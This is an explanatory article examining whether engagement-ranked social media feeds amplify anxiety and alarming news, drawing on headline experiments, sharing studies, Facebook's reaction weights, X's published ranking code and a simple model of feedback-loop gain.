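# Algorithmic doom spirals: whether recommendation feeds amplify anxiety and alarming news

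## What is an algorithmic doom spiral, and why do people fear it?

An algorithmic doom spiral is a feedback loop that people fear can form between a person and a social media feed. In this loop, the feed's software shows more alarming posts to someone who pays attention to them, which makes that person more anxious and more likely to look at the next one. For example, a woman might open a video app at ten in the evening to see what her friends have posted. The fourth item is a clip of a missile strike on an apartment block, and she watches it twice. The app records how long she watches, even though she presses no button. A few items later it shows her another clip from the same war, then a retired officer explaining how the fighting could spread, then advice on packing an emergency bag. At eleven she is still watching and feels worse than when she started.

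Many people will recognise some of this. Sara Bock, who interviewed the psychiatry professor Susan Tapert for the University of California, San Diego, describes a similar scene in which a quick look at the news or TikTok turns into an hour and ends with a pounding heart. But people fear a cycle of cause and effect that repeats over days and weeks, and one bad evening can't show what caused what. If the war began that afternoon, every feed and every front page would have been full of it. The woman may also have been worried before she picked up the phone.

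### The habit and the word

The reader's part in the loop is doomscrolling, which means continuing to read distressing news or posts online even though it makes the reader feel worse. In *Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults*, a review of 44 studies, Li and Yin (2026) distinguish it from related behaviours by both the content and the trouble people have stopping. Problematic social media use means losing control over time on a platform, whatever the content. Exposure to negative news can happen just once, and the reader may have no trouble stopping. Three hours of cooking videos are therefore not doomscrolling, and neither is reading a grim front page over breakfast. Reading casualty reports in bed for twenty minutes while wanting to be asleep probably is. In Bock's interview, Tapert distinguishes doomscrolling from staying informed by the reader's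 intent, emotional state and degree of control.

The line is less clear in survey data. *Psychometric Validation of the Arabic Doomscrolling Scale*, a study of young Saudi adults, found that people with higher doomscrolling scores also tended to spend more time on social media each day and report more problematic use. At the University of Florida, Bhakti Sharma, Susanna Lee and Benjamin Johnson built an early doomscrolling questionnaire. Roldán Hernández (2022), in *Study Finds “Doomscrolling” is a New, Unique Behavior*, reported that their results distinguished doomscrollers from people who simply want to keep up with the news. The three researchers could not tell whether doomscrolling causes anxiety or anxiety causes doomscrolling, though they suspected that each feeds the other. Sharpe, Tyndall and colleagues, in *The Influence of Doomscrolling on Mental Health*, found 17 empirical studies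 and criticized shifting definitions, single-question measures and scales that had not been properly validated.

Nobody knows who coined the word "doomscrolling". The language columnist Ben Zimmer (2020), in *‘Doomscrolling’*, found it in two unrelated tweets from 7 and 8 October 2018. Calla Mounkes, who wrote the earlier tweet, remembered using the word for at least a year before that. An etymology site's entry, *doomscroll / doomscrolling* (2020), dates the two-word form "doom scroll", as a description of Twitter, to April 2018. The entry also includes a 2013 use by a soap opera fan, who meant the text crossing the bottom of a television screen.

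The pandemic made the word "doomscrolling" common. On 14 March 2020 Ellen Muehlberger, a historian of early Christianity at the University of Michigan, asked her Twitter followers whether they wanted to keep "nervously doomscrolling" or brush up on a language. Ten days later the word appeared in the Winnipeg Free Press and on Urban Dictionary. For a while "doomsurfing" was a rival term, which Kevin Roose used in the New York Times on 20 March. Merriam-Webster's *On 'Doomsurfing' and 'Doomscrolling'* traces both words, and the dictionary added "doomscrolling" in September 2023.

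Those early uses describe something readers do to themselves. One of the first Urban Dictionary entries blames a "dopamine loop" in the reader and leaves out software. Complaints about the software had been growing separately. In November 2018, a month after the two tweets, Pew Research Center's *Algorithms in action* described widespread concern that social media sites promoted posts that grab attention and harm users, with misinformation, sensationalism and "hate clicks" as examples. The idea of an algorithmic doom spiral combines the two complaints, which are easy to confuse. Tapert, for instance, describes a spiral in which anxiety leads to more scrolling and scrolling to more anxiety. That could happen on a newspaper's website where everyone sees the same front page, whereas an algorithmic spiral requires software that changes what the reader sees next.

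### How a feed chooses the next item

That software is a recommender system, a program that predicts which items a user will respond to and chooses or orders what the user sees. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed. According to the description that accompanies the code, which X (2026) updated in May, the system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from a search across the whole platform for posts that might suit that user. A model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate, and X combines those estimates into a single weighted score for each post, which decides the order. Filters also remove some posts, according to a walkthrough of the code by codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*.

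X's engineers say they removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb from this process. The model works from the user's own history of likes, replies and shares, according to the copy of their description on HackerNoon. Such a system can therefore favour frightening posts without being programmed to. If the woman with the phone tends to respond to war clips, the model will rate her as more likely to respond to the next one, as it would for any other subject. People at the company still decide which responses count and by how much.

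This is engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by predicted clicks, replies, shares, likes or viewing time. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) described the code that Twitter (now X) first published in March 2023 as a standard system of the kind that most major platforms run.

The usual alternative is the reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, generally from accounts the user follows. Researchers often use it as the baseline for measuring amplification, which is how much more of a kind of content a ranking shows than a stated comparison feed would. But a chronological feed can also favor some content. An account that posts forty times a day takes up forty places in it, and someone who follows a dozen war reporters will see a lot of grim news even without a prediction model.

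Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to political opponents, compared with a reverse-chronological baseline. This is good evidence that ranking can change the emotional tone of a feed. But a ranking could amplify anger at the other party without amplifying fear of a war, or the reverse, so it matters which emotion a study measures.

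### The five steps

For the spiral to work as people fear, several things have to be true at once:

- Selection: people choose alarming items over other items.
- Ranking: the system shows more alarming items in response.
- Mood: seeing those items raises anxiety.
- Return: anxiety leads people to choose more such items.
- Supply: publishers and users produce more of what spreads.

The first four can happen on one person's phone in a single night. Supply changes more slowly and affects everyone's feeds, as editors and posters learn what spreads.

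Any of these can be true while the spiral is false. Newspaper readers could prefer disasters to routine local news long before anyone ranked a feed, so selection needs no algorithm. A system might show a user more war clips that the user scrolls past without feeling much. Alarming posts might raise anxiety for half an hour but have no effect by morning. Anxious people might look at more bad news only because they always did, without the feed making them more anxious. Some may well avoid bad news instead. And publishers might run more frightening headlines because those sell, which would make every feed more alarming without any feed responding to one reader's anxiety.

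Sharpe and colleagues describe the loop much as its critics do, with distressing posts drawing more interaction, becoming more visible and then drawing still more interaction. They also say that the algorithms' precise influence on doomscrolling is still debated, partly because platforms rarely give researchers access to their systems and most studies rely on simulations or indirect observation.

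Even if all five steps are real, the loop can still settle down. Suppose a new war puts ten extra alarming clips a day into the woman's feed. They worry her, so she lingers on them, and her lingering brings three more. Those three lead to about one more, and after that the additions are too small to notice. She ends up with around fourteen extra clips a day, where the war alone would have given her ten. Her feed is worse, but it has stopped getting worse. The loop would run away only if each round added at least as many clips as the one before, so that ten clips led to ten more or to twelve. Which case occurs depends on the loop gain, the fraction of an initial rise that comes back as a further rise after one pass. Even a runaway loop would eventually hit a ceiling, since the woman has only so many hours in which to watch.

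So the size of each step matters as much as its existence. Psychologists often report size in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely people's scores normally spread around the average. For example, an anxiety questionnaire might have an average score of 50 and an SD of 10, with about two-thirds of people scoring between 40 and 60. If a week of alarming videos raised the average to 52, the effect would be 0.2 SD, which researchers usually call small. The typical viewer would then score higher than about 58 per cent of people who had not watched the videos, compared with 50 per cent if the videos had no effect.

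A small effect can still matter when a feed reaches hundreds of millions of people. An average rise of two points could mean that everybody became slightly more anxious, or that one person in ten became much more anxious and the rest didn't change. The second result would worry a doctor far more. Measuring the effect just after one sitting also doesn't show whether the next sitting adds to it.

### The older worry about television

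People worried that media could make audiences afraid long before recommendation feeds existed. In the 1970s George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued that people who watched a lot of violent television came to see the world as more dangerous than it was. Their work became known as cultivation research, and the state of mind it described became known as "mean world syndrome". Sharpe and colleagues trace the idea to a 1976 paper by Gerbner and Gross and treat it as a forerunner of today's concern, including the suggestion that frightened viewers look for more material that confirms their fears.

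The comparison with television is limited because a broadcaster in 1976 sent the same police drama to every home, however nervous a viewer became. Sharpe and colleagues note that a theory built on passive viewing doesn't fully account for interactive and personalised media. Television could plausibly cause the mood step, and ratings gave producers a crude version of the supply step, but television couldn't rank programmes for one frightened viewer.

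The television debate also had trouble separating cause from correlation. If heavy viewers are more fearful than light viewers, the programmes may be responsible, or people in rough neighbourhoods may have good reason to fear crime and also stay in more in the evening, watching television. Similarly, a survey that finds heavy users of a feed to be more anxious doesn't show whether the feed made them so.

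### What people think feeds amplify

Much of the public already assumes that the ranking step happens. Steve Rathje and colleagues asked 511 Americans, in a sample matched to the population by age, gender and race, what goes viral on social media and what should. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* reports that participants expected negative content, high-arousal content (material that excites or agitates), moral outrage, divisive posts and misinformation to spread, but thought none of it should. They wanted accurate, nuanced and educational material to go viral but did not expect it to. Answers differed little by political orientation. The categories closest to alarming news are "negative" and "high-arousal", although high-arousal content can also include funny videos.

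What people say they want (their stated preferences) can differ from what their behaviour suggests they want (their revealed preferences). Engagement-based ranking uses the behaviour. Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The Psychology of Virality*, doubt that sharing reveals what people want at all, since widely shared content is often not widely liked.

Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) held similar beliefs. They thought that algorithms rely mainly on engagement, and they blamed the results on the pull of controversy, the platforms' need for revenue and very active users whose voices the software amplifies. One said a feed built to maximise engagement was "more about shock value and entertainment". YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46 per cent of Americans prefer a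 chronological feed and 26 per cent an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users, 38 per cent prefer chronological and 44 per cent algorithmic. Those users may like what ranking gives them, or people who dislike it may spend less time on social media.

Pew surveyed more than 45,000 people in 37 countries about social media. The share who consider it bad for democracy rose in 16 of the 26 countries with earlier figures, according to AsiaOne's *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026). That result concerns politics and is weak evidence about anxiety. A 2025 poll of 1,000 American adults, Verasight's *Many Americans say a sizable share of their social feed is negative*, is more relevant to the doom spiral. Half of respondents said that at least half of what they see is negative or distressing, while 16 per cent said that none of it is.

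Americans in one study guessed that nearly half of Facebook users share false or misleading news, when the figure in existing data was about 8.5 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans vastly overestimate how toxic social media really is, study finds*. Participants could generally recognise a harmful post when they saw one, so they erred in generalising from what they had seen. But the number of people who post harmful content is a poor guide to how much of it other users see. A few very active accounts can fill a large part of a feed if the ranking favours them, so a user who overestimates how many people post such content may still describe their own feed correctly.

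## Do people choose alarming news over other news?

People tend to favour bad news, but usually by a small margin, and the evidence that they favour frightening news in particular is weak. Much of the best evidence comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 and known for clickbait. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines for a single story. They picked the most promising few, showed each to a random group of visitors and counted the clicks. Because the groups were random, a difference in clicks can't be explained by one headline having reached keener readers.

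### The Upworthy experiments

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used these tests to find out whether negative words attract readers. Of the 22,743 experiments, they kept the 12,448 that compared differently worded headlines for the same story. Those contained about 53,700 headlines, which drew 2.8 million clicks. They counted how many words in each headline appear on a standard list of negative terms. The most common were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while each positive word lowered it by about 1 per cent.

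That 2.3 per cent is a relative change. Visitors clicked on an average headline about 139 times for every 10,000 times it appeared, so one more negative word would bring the figure to about 142. Three extra clicks per 10,000 matter to a publisher with millions of visitors, but the effect is too small to suggest that people can't resist negative headlines. Other differences between headlines could matter far more. In one test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click rate of 0.92 per cent. Another for the same story, which asked supporters of the troops to spare 12 minutes, had a rate of 0.21 per cent. The first is much darker, but it also gives the reader a far better idea of what the story is about.

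Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, tried to predict the winner in each of 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. Their model used the headlines' wording, including emotional words, length and pronouns. Negative words helped a headline win, as did words such as "I" and "she", but the model picked the winner only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Negative words may have a larger effect in combination with others. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, another analysis of the Upworthy tests, reports a 9.9 per cent higher click rate for headlines that were negative and also mentioned a group identity.

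Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, reported signs that 22 per cent of its tests had not assigned visitors to headlines properly, probably because a server stored one version of the page and showed it to everybody for a while. Robertson's team and Gligorić's team both repeated their analyses without the suspect tests and got almost identical results. Counting words is a crude way to judge tone, so Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, had two large language models rate the headlines instead. Negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive headlines no longer attracted fewer.

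### Fear did not behave like sadness

Fearful words made Upworthy headlines slightly less likely to be clicked, the opposite of what the doom spiral idea would lead us to expect. Robertson's team had predicted that words linked to fear, anger and sadness would all attract clicks, but only sad words did. An increase of one standard deviation in a headline's share of sad words raised the odds of a click by 0.7 per cent, while the same increase in fearful words lowered them by 0.7 per cent. Angry words had no clear effect, although the data couldn't rule out a small one.

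This result counts against the idea that any frightening headline attracts readers. It is weaker evidence about news of war or disease, because Gligorić and colleagues found that Upworthy's most frequent topics were everyday life and entertainment, including children, school and family. A fearful word in a headline about school is very different from news that a war might reach the reader's city. The word lists also miss a lot. Robertson and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between the lists' scores for positive and negative tone and the opinions of human judges.

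### Other websites, other readers

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* draws on a much larger set of tests, with more than 150,000 headline experiments from 398 news platforms worldwide. It reports that negative wording had no average effect on engagement. Results differed sharply between platforms, and differences in content did not explain why.

The researchers then ran five experiments with 8,369 participants, which suggested that the effect of negative language depends on the reader's purpose. People who wanted credible information tended to see it as an attempt to manipulate them, and they lost interest even when the topic was important. For people who wanted to enjoy themselves, it could make a story more appealing. Upworthy's visitors may have been mostly in the second group. If so, its results are a poor guide to how people read a newspaper site, though perhaps a better one to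 how they use a video app to relax.

All these headline tests change the wording but keep the story the same. They can show that people choose a headline about a school more often when it says "awful" instead of "surprising", but not whether someone would pick a story about a missile strike over a recipe, which is closer to the choice a feed offers.

Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, studied six months of choices between real stories by about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews and found evidence of lasting differences between individuals. A personalised feed could therefore respond to a minority who reliably choose the grimmest story, even if most users do not.

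### How the body reacts

In *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) measured people's physical reactions to news in 17 countries on six continents. About 1,100 participants wore finger sensors while watching seven BBC World News stories in random order, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*. The sensors measured pulse and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly more. On average, participants reacted more strongly to the negative stories on both measures.

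Individual responses varied widely around the average, and the difference in skin conductance was statistically significant in only nine of the 17 countries. Soroka and colleagues took the variation as a sign that positive news has a larger audience than editors assume, and suggested that journalists reconsider the rule that "if it bleeds, it leads".

A Dutch team, Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, later repeated part of the experiment with 97 people and four of the original clips in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* (2024). The negative clips showed a fire in a Peruvian town and food shortages in Niger, and the positive ones showed zoo gorillas returning to the wild and an 11-year-old who makes animated films. The effect on skin conductance was less than half as large as in the original study, and small enough that it could be due to chance. But with so few participants,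 the result was also consistent with an effect of the original size, so it neither confirms nor overturns the earlier finding.

Participants rated the negative clips as much more unpleasant but the positive clips as more arousing, with an average of 6.5 on a nine-point scale against 4.8 for the negative ones. How much they sweated was almost unrelated to their own ratings. Nobody in either experiment could choose what to watch, so the results don't show whether a viewer whose palms sweat during a report on a fire wants to see more or to stop watching.

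### What people pass on

People favour bad news more strongly when they share articles than when they click on them. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to each of 95,282 articles that the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post published between 2019 and 2021. Negative articles received 91 per cent more shares than other articles with similar characteristics. The difference was 98 per cent on Facebook and 34 per cent on Twitter.

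Those figures are much larger than the ones from Upworthy, but the method is weaker. The researchers couldn't assign the articles' tone at random, and a grim article may simply report a bigger event. They adjusted for many features of each article, and the result held when they accounted for topic. But the pandemic dominated the news for most of those three years, and no adjustment can fully separate the tone of a report about it from its importance. The study also measured negativity in general, so it can't show whether fear, anger or sadness caused the effect. Anger probably contributed, since negative articles about politicians from the opposing side spread especially well.

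Fear might still help a story spread even if it discourages clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click and share for different reasons. People usually read in private but share in front of others, and sharing can show loyalty to a group or build a reputation. A warning is also useful to other people, so someone who would rather not read about a contaminated water supply may still send the link to their neighbours.

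Earlier research on sharing is mixed. Watson and colleagues mention a study of Dutch news in which positive tone predicted sharing better than negative tone did, and another in which positive New York Times articles were more likely to reach the newspaper's "most emailed" list. Who receives the news may partly explain the mixed results. *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures than for ordinary users* describes evidence that people pass negative material to distant contacts and positive material to close ones. People tend to email those they know well, while public posts mostly reach acquaintances and strangers.

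### Why bad news attracts attention

The usual explanation is that people watch for threats. Ignoring a warning could get someone hurt, while ignoring good news only loses them an opportunity, so evolution may have favoured people who noticed danger first. Infants already pay more attention to negative information, which suggests that people don't learn the habit entirely from the media. But fearful headlines did badly on Upworthy, which threat-monitoring doesn't explain on its own. The theory may apply only when readers think the danger could reach them.

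A second explanation is that uncertainty about a threat gives people a reason to keep checking the news, because the next report might tell them whether they are safe. *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults' Mental Health* describes a similar explanation, in which people learn to watch for bad news because uncertainty and conflict disturb what they expect from life. People also seem to interpret uncertain events negatively. *'A fiction author can do anything, we're bound by the facts'* describes an experiment in which participants passed stories from one to the next, and ambiguous events became negative along the way.

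People may also choose alarming news because they want what is unusual, and bad news often is. A bridge collapse, for example, is news because it is rare. Consistent with this, Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks as the years went by, which Robertson and colleagues interpret as a sign that the style worked best while it was new. If shock wears off in the same way, alarming posts should attract less attention as a feed fills up with them, unless they keep getting more shocking.

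These explanations affect how to interpret a click. Readers click before they have seen the story, so a click can't show that they were glad to have opened it. Suppose the woman with the phone opens a report on the missile strike to check that it missed her cousin's street. She learns that it did, which is all she wanted to know, but the app records an interest in missile strikes. Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt. Watson and colleagues also cite research in which people chose negative stories despite saying that they wanted more positive news.

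### How publishers and users respond

Publishers don't always act on an incentive to alarm people. Upworthy's editors saw the results of every test, so they knew that negative words in headlines attracted more clicks. Yet the site's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones. Upworthy sold itself as a source of positive news, and a small gain in clicks may not have been worth damaging that reputation.

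Knutson, Hsu and colleagues at Stanford University (2024) studied a wider range of outlets in *News source bias and sentiment on social media*, analysing almost 30 million Twitter posts by 182 American news sources between 2011 and 2020. Software sorted the posts by valence and arousal. For example, it counted a report of an intruder shot dead as negative and high-arousal, and a report of stricter vaccine guidelines as negative and low-arousal. About 47 per cent of posts contained negative content and 26 per cent positive content.

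High-arousal negative posts were also reposted more, ranking on average 3.3 percentile points higher than an outlet's other posts from the same year. Low-arousal negative posts ranked less than one point higher, and high-arousal positive posts ranked 1.6 points lower, so high arousal alone was not enough to increase reposts. Because the high-arousal negative category combines anxiety with anger, these results don't establish that frightening posts did well. Repost counts also depend on which posts Twitter showed people, not only on what people chose to share.

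The most politically biased outlets, on both left and right, posted more of this high-arousal negative material than balanced ones, and the gap widened over the decade. For balanced outlets, the repost advantage of such material grew by about 0.4 percentile points a year. In Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024), Knutson attributes this to balanced outlets following biased ones to gain engagement. That is plausible, but reposts measure audience response, so the increase is clearer evidence of a growing reward for alarming posts than of editors copying their rivals.

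*How should we approach negative news in the media* describes an apparent rise in negative sentiment in news content and headlines, including fear, anger, disgust and sadness. Social media could have contributed. Watson and colleagues argue that journalists who see their grimmest articles spread furthest have a reason to write more of them. If they do, people who don't use social media will also get more bad news. But we can't tell from a trend over time how much of the rise is due to feeds rather than to events, or to competition for readers that would have existed anyway.

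Ordinary users face a similar incentive, since they learn from likes and reposts which posts work. The reward for negativity appears to be larger for public figures than for other users, though, and Stanford HAI notes that individual users, unlike news organisations, tend to post more positive content than negative. Their tone is different when they discuss news. *The speed of news in Twitter (X) versus radio* compares how people discussed the same kinds of news events in each medium, and finds that Twitter users in general were the most negative and outraged, prominent accounts less so, and radio speakers the least. Users may have learned to write that way on Twitter, but Twitter may also have attracted people who were already angry, and radio producers can keep angry callers off the air.

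## How could a ranking system turn worry into more worrying posts?

A ranking system can turn worry into more worrying posts by learning which posts a user responds to, without detecting worry itself. The size of this effect depends on the user's behaviour and on how much weight the company gives to each kind of response.

### The scoring rule

Engagement-based rankings generally give each post a score by a rule of this kind:

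score = Σₖ wₖ × pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that this user will make response k, such as a like or a reply, and wₖ is the weight the company puts on that response. The software multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results and puts the highest-scoring posts first. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its version of the formula, according to Narayanan. It covered ten kinds of response. Milli and colleagues note that one of these was lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

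Suppose the woman with the phone has two posts waiting for her. One is a report that the war could spread, and the other is a friend's photo of a new garden. These are invented numbers:

| Response | Weight | Chance for the war report | Chance for the garden photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 4% | 20% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 6% | 2% |
| Comment | 30 | 1% | 1% |
| **Score** | | **0.64** | **0.60** |

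The war report scores (1 × 0.04) + (5 × 0.06) + (30 × 0.01) = 0.64, so it comes first, even though the woman is five times as likely to like the photo. Now suppose the company cuts the weight of an emoji reaction from 5 to 1.5, while the posts and the woman stay the same. The report's score falls to 0.43 and the photo's to 0.53, so the photo comes first.

The order can also change while the weights stay fixed. If she spends the evening commenting on war reports, the model might raise its estimate that she will comment on the next one from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. With a weight of 30, that adds 0.15 to the report's score and puts it back on top. This second kind of change can form a loop, because her comments move similar reports up the feed, where she may comment on them too.

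Real weights vary widely. On Twitter in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet, according to a file quoted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. X released more of its ranking code in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). A blog walkthrough of that code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and minus 234 for reporting the post.

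The walkthrough explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have already done. Some people therefore misread those figures when they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare responses need large weights to have any influence. For example, a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance that a viewer will report a post lowers its score by 0.234 points, about as much as a 47 per cent chance of a like would raise it.

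The numbers also change often. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a like was worth 0.708 by December 2026, and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had grown from 43.2 points in August to 55.72. Both accounts come from individuals who read the code with the help of AI tools, so some details may be wrong.

### Facebook's reaction buttons

Facebook is the best-documented case of a company changing these weights. In 2016 it gave users five emoji reactions besides the like: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted each of these reactions as five likes. Their source was internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Staff reasoned that because choosing an emoji took an extra step, it suggested that the post had made a stronger impression.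 In public, Facebook said it weighted reactions only "a little more than likes".

In early 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, a reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor based on how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gives the same values for those three responses, but puts a reply to an event invitation as high as 30 points, where Metz has 15.

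The weight of the angry reaction then fell in stages:

| Period | Like | Love and sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2018 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| By the end of 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before the last cut | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September or October 2020 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Merrill and Oremus say the cut to zero happened in September 2020. Metz describes a staff post of 15 September in which the cut was planned for around 1 October, so the announcement may have come a little before the change.

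One Facebook employee raised this problem in advance, asking whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more "controversial than agreeable content", according to Nieman Lab (2021). In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on false health claims and low-quality political news. After Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, they found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", and were as active on Facebook as before.

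"Disturbing" and "graphic" posts are closer to alarming news than most of what researchers measure, so this is useful evidence that a weight can affect how much alarming news people see. But Merrill and Oremus don't report how large the drop was. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments and raised the weights of "love" and "sad" in the same round of changes, so the angry button's new weight may not explain the whole drop. None of the buttons expressed fear, so a reader frightened by an earthquake report might have pressed "sad", which now counted for more.

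The fivefold weight also arguably boosted more than anger. In a typical week in 2020, users pressed "angry" 429 million times and "love" 11 billion times, so while the two had equal weight, "love" brought in about 26 times as many points. Reason (2021), an American magazine, argued that some posts ought to make people angry, such as videos of police abusing innocent people. Facebook employees made a similar point about protest movements against corrupt governments. These are good reasons not to treat every angry reaction as a sign of harm. They don't contradict the finding about disturbing posts, because angry reactions can be a small share of the total and still make a large difference to the posts that attract most of them.

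A ranking system can also count a user's dislike as interest. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged people to press the angry button to show that they disliked something. At the time, pressing it led the software to show them more of the same.

Lowering a harmful post's score didn't always move it down Facebook's feed. The average post had a score of a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score of a billion stayed at the top even after Facebook halved its score.

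Publishers and politicians noticed what Facebook's new ranking rewarded. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that it favoured divisive posts and "extremely disturbing news", among other things. Peretti had a commercial interest, since the change had reduced BuzzFeed's traffic. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and saw the same pattern when looking at 13 other popular publishers and sites. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. A party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own choices, and these posts were political attacks, not frightening news. Even so, the team's account is more direct evidence that ranking changes what people post than a rise in negative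 headlines would be, because the people producing the posts gave the ranking as their reason.

The ranking also raised posts in a user's feed if it predicted that people, including strangers, would comment on or share them as they passed from one user to the next. Facebook reduced this effect for political and health information in spring 2020, after early tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change if it meant less engagement.

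### How much can the loop add?

Facebook's weights applied to everyone, so they don't show whether one user's worried behaviour led to more worrying posts in that user's own feed. That depends on the loop gain, which was 0.3 for the woman who got ten more alarming clips a day in her feed when a war began.

Call the first rise A and the loop gain g. The first pass through the loop adds gA, the second adds g²A, and the total is

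A + gA + g²A + g³A + … = A / (1 − g), as long as g is less than 1.

For the woman's feed, the total is 10 / 0.7, or a little over 14 clips. The total is 1.25 times the first rise at a gain of 0.2, twice the first rise at 0.5, and ten times at 0.9. At a gain of 1, the rise continues until the feed is full. These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real feed.

A stronger loop also takes longer to reach its full effect. At a gain of 0.5, five passes produce 97 per cent of the eventual rise, but at 0.9 they produce only 41 per cent. If each pass took a day, a three-day experiment on the stronger loop would measure about a quarter of its full effect.

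Small changes to a feed have large effects near the limit. Lowering the gain from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the total by about an eighth, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves it. Something similar happens when posts spread from person to person. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan describes a simulation in which a post would normally reach most of a network. Making users 10 per cent less likely to see the post hardly changed its reach, but making them 20 per cent less likely cut it to a tenth.

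Some of the gain can arise without anxiety. The woman may watch a war clip because it is gripping, and the system may then show her another, even if her mood doesn't change. Suppose this accounts for 0.25 of her loop gain of 0.3, and anxiety for the other 0.05. Without the anxiety, she would see about 13 extra clips a day instead of 14. A feed that quickly fills with whatever someone watches has a strong feedback loop, but only the part that works through anxiety is a doom spiral.

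The gain can also be negative. If worry led her to skip the next few clips, the system would learn to show her fewer. At a gain of minus 0.3, the ten extra clips from the war would fall to fewer than eight.

### What makes the loop stronger or weaker

Learning from viewing time is likely to strengthen the loop. Every post produces a viewing time, so the system can learn from people who would never like or share a clip of a missile strike. But viewing time is hard to interpret, since twenty seconds on a post could reflect fascination, dread or an interruption. Milli and colleagues describe a related concern, that lingering is more impulsive than deliberate choice, so software trained on it will favor the posts people view on impulse.

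Companies weight viewing time very differently. In X's August 2026 code, each predicted second of viewing was worth 0.004 points, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Thirty predicted seconds would therefore add 0.12 points, as much as a 24 per cent chance of a like. YouTube has ranked videos mainly by expected watch time since 2012, according to Narayanan. Before that, it ranked them by clicks, which encouraged misleading thumbnails.

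On TikTok, viewing time alone can change a feed within days. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested this with 30 new accounts that first searched for terms related to depression or loneliness. Some accounts then watched every mental-health video for 25 seconds longer than usual and skipped everything else, without liking or following anything. Mental-health videos grew to about 45 per cent of their recommendations, compared with 11 to 13 per cent for accounts that skipped such videos.

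The videos included supportive advice as well as distressing material, and none were about news. On the accounts that kept watching, their share rose for several days and then levelled off well before they filled the feed, which would fit a loop that weakens as the videos take up more of the feed. A simpler explanation may be that the accounts followed a fixed script, so they couldn't become more anxious or watch for longer as the week went on. The test therefore measured how TikTok responded to steady behaviour, and can't be used to estimate the loop gain for a person whose behaviour changes.

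Too little exploration, which means showing some items to learn whether they appeal to the user, can also strengthen the loop. If the woman's feed contains only war clips, the system has little chance to learn that she would rather watch someone build a greenhouse. It may then count her continued viewing of war clips as confirmation of its predictions.

Boredom weakens this feedback loop, although a war that produces new footage every hour may delay the boredom. Variety rules can also help. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X gives a second post by the same author 62.5 per cent of its score and a third 43.75 per cent, with a minimum of 25 per cent. X also reserves a route into the feed for little-seen posts from small accounts, and a later step penalises posts that are too similar to one another. But the feed could still show twelve different worrying posts about the same war if each came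 from a different author.

Users can also interrupt the loop by closing the app, or end it by deleting the app. Measuring the loop's gain only among people who are still scrolling can therefore mislead, because those the feed upset most may already have left.

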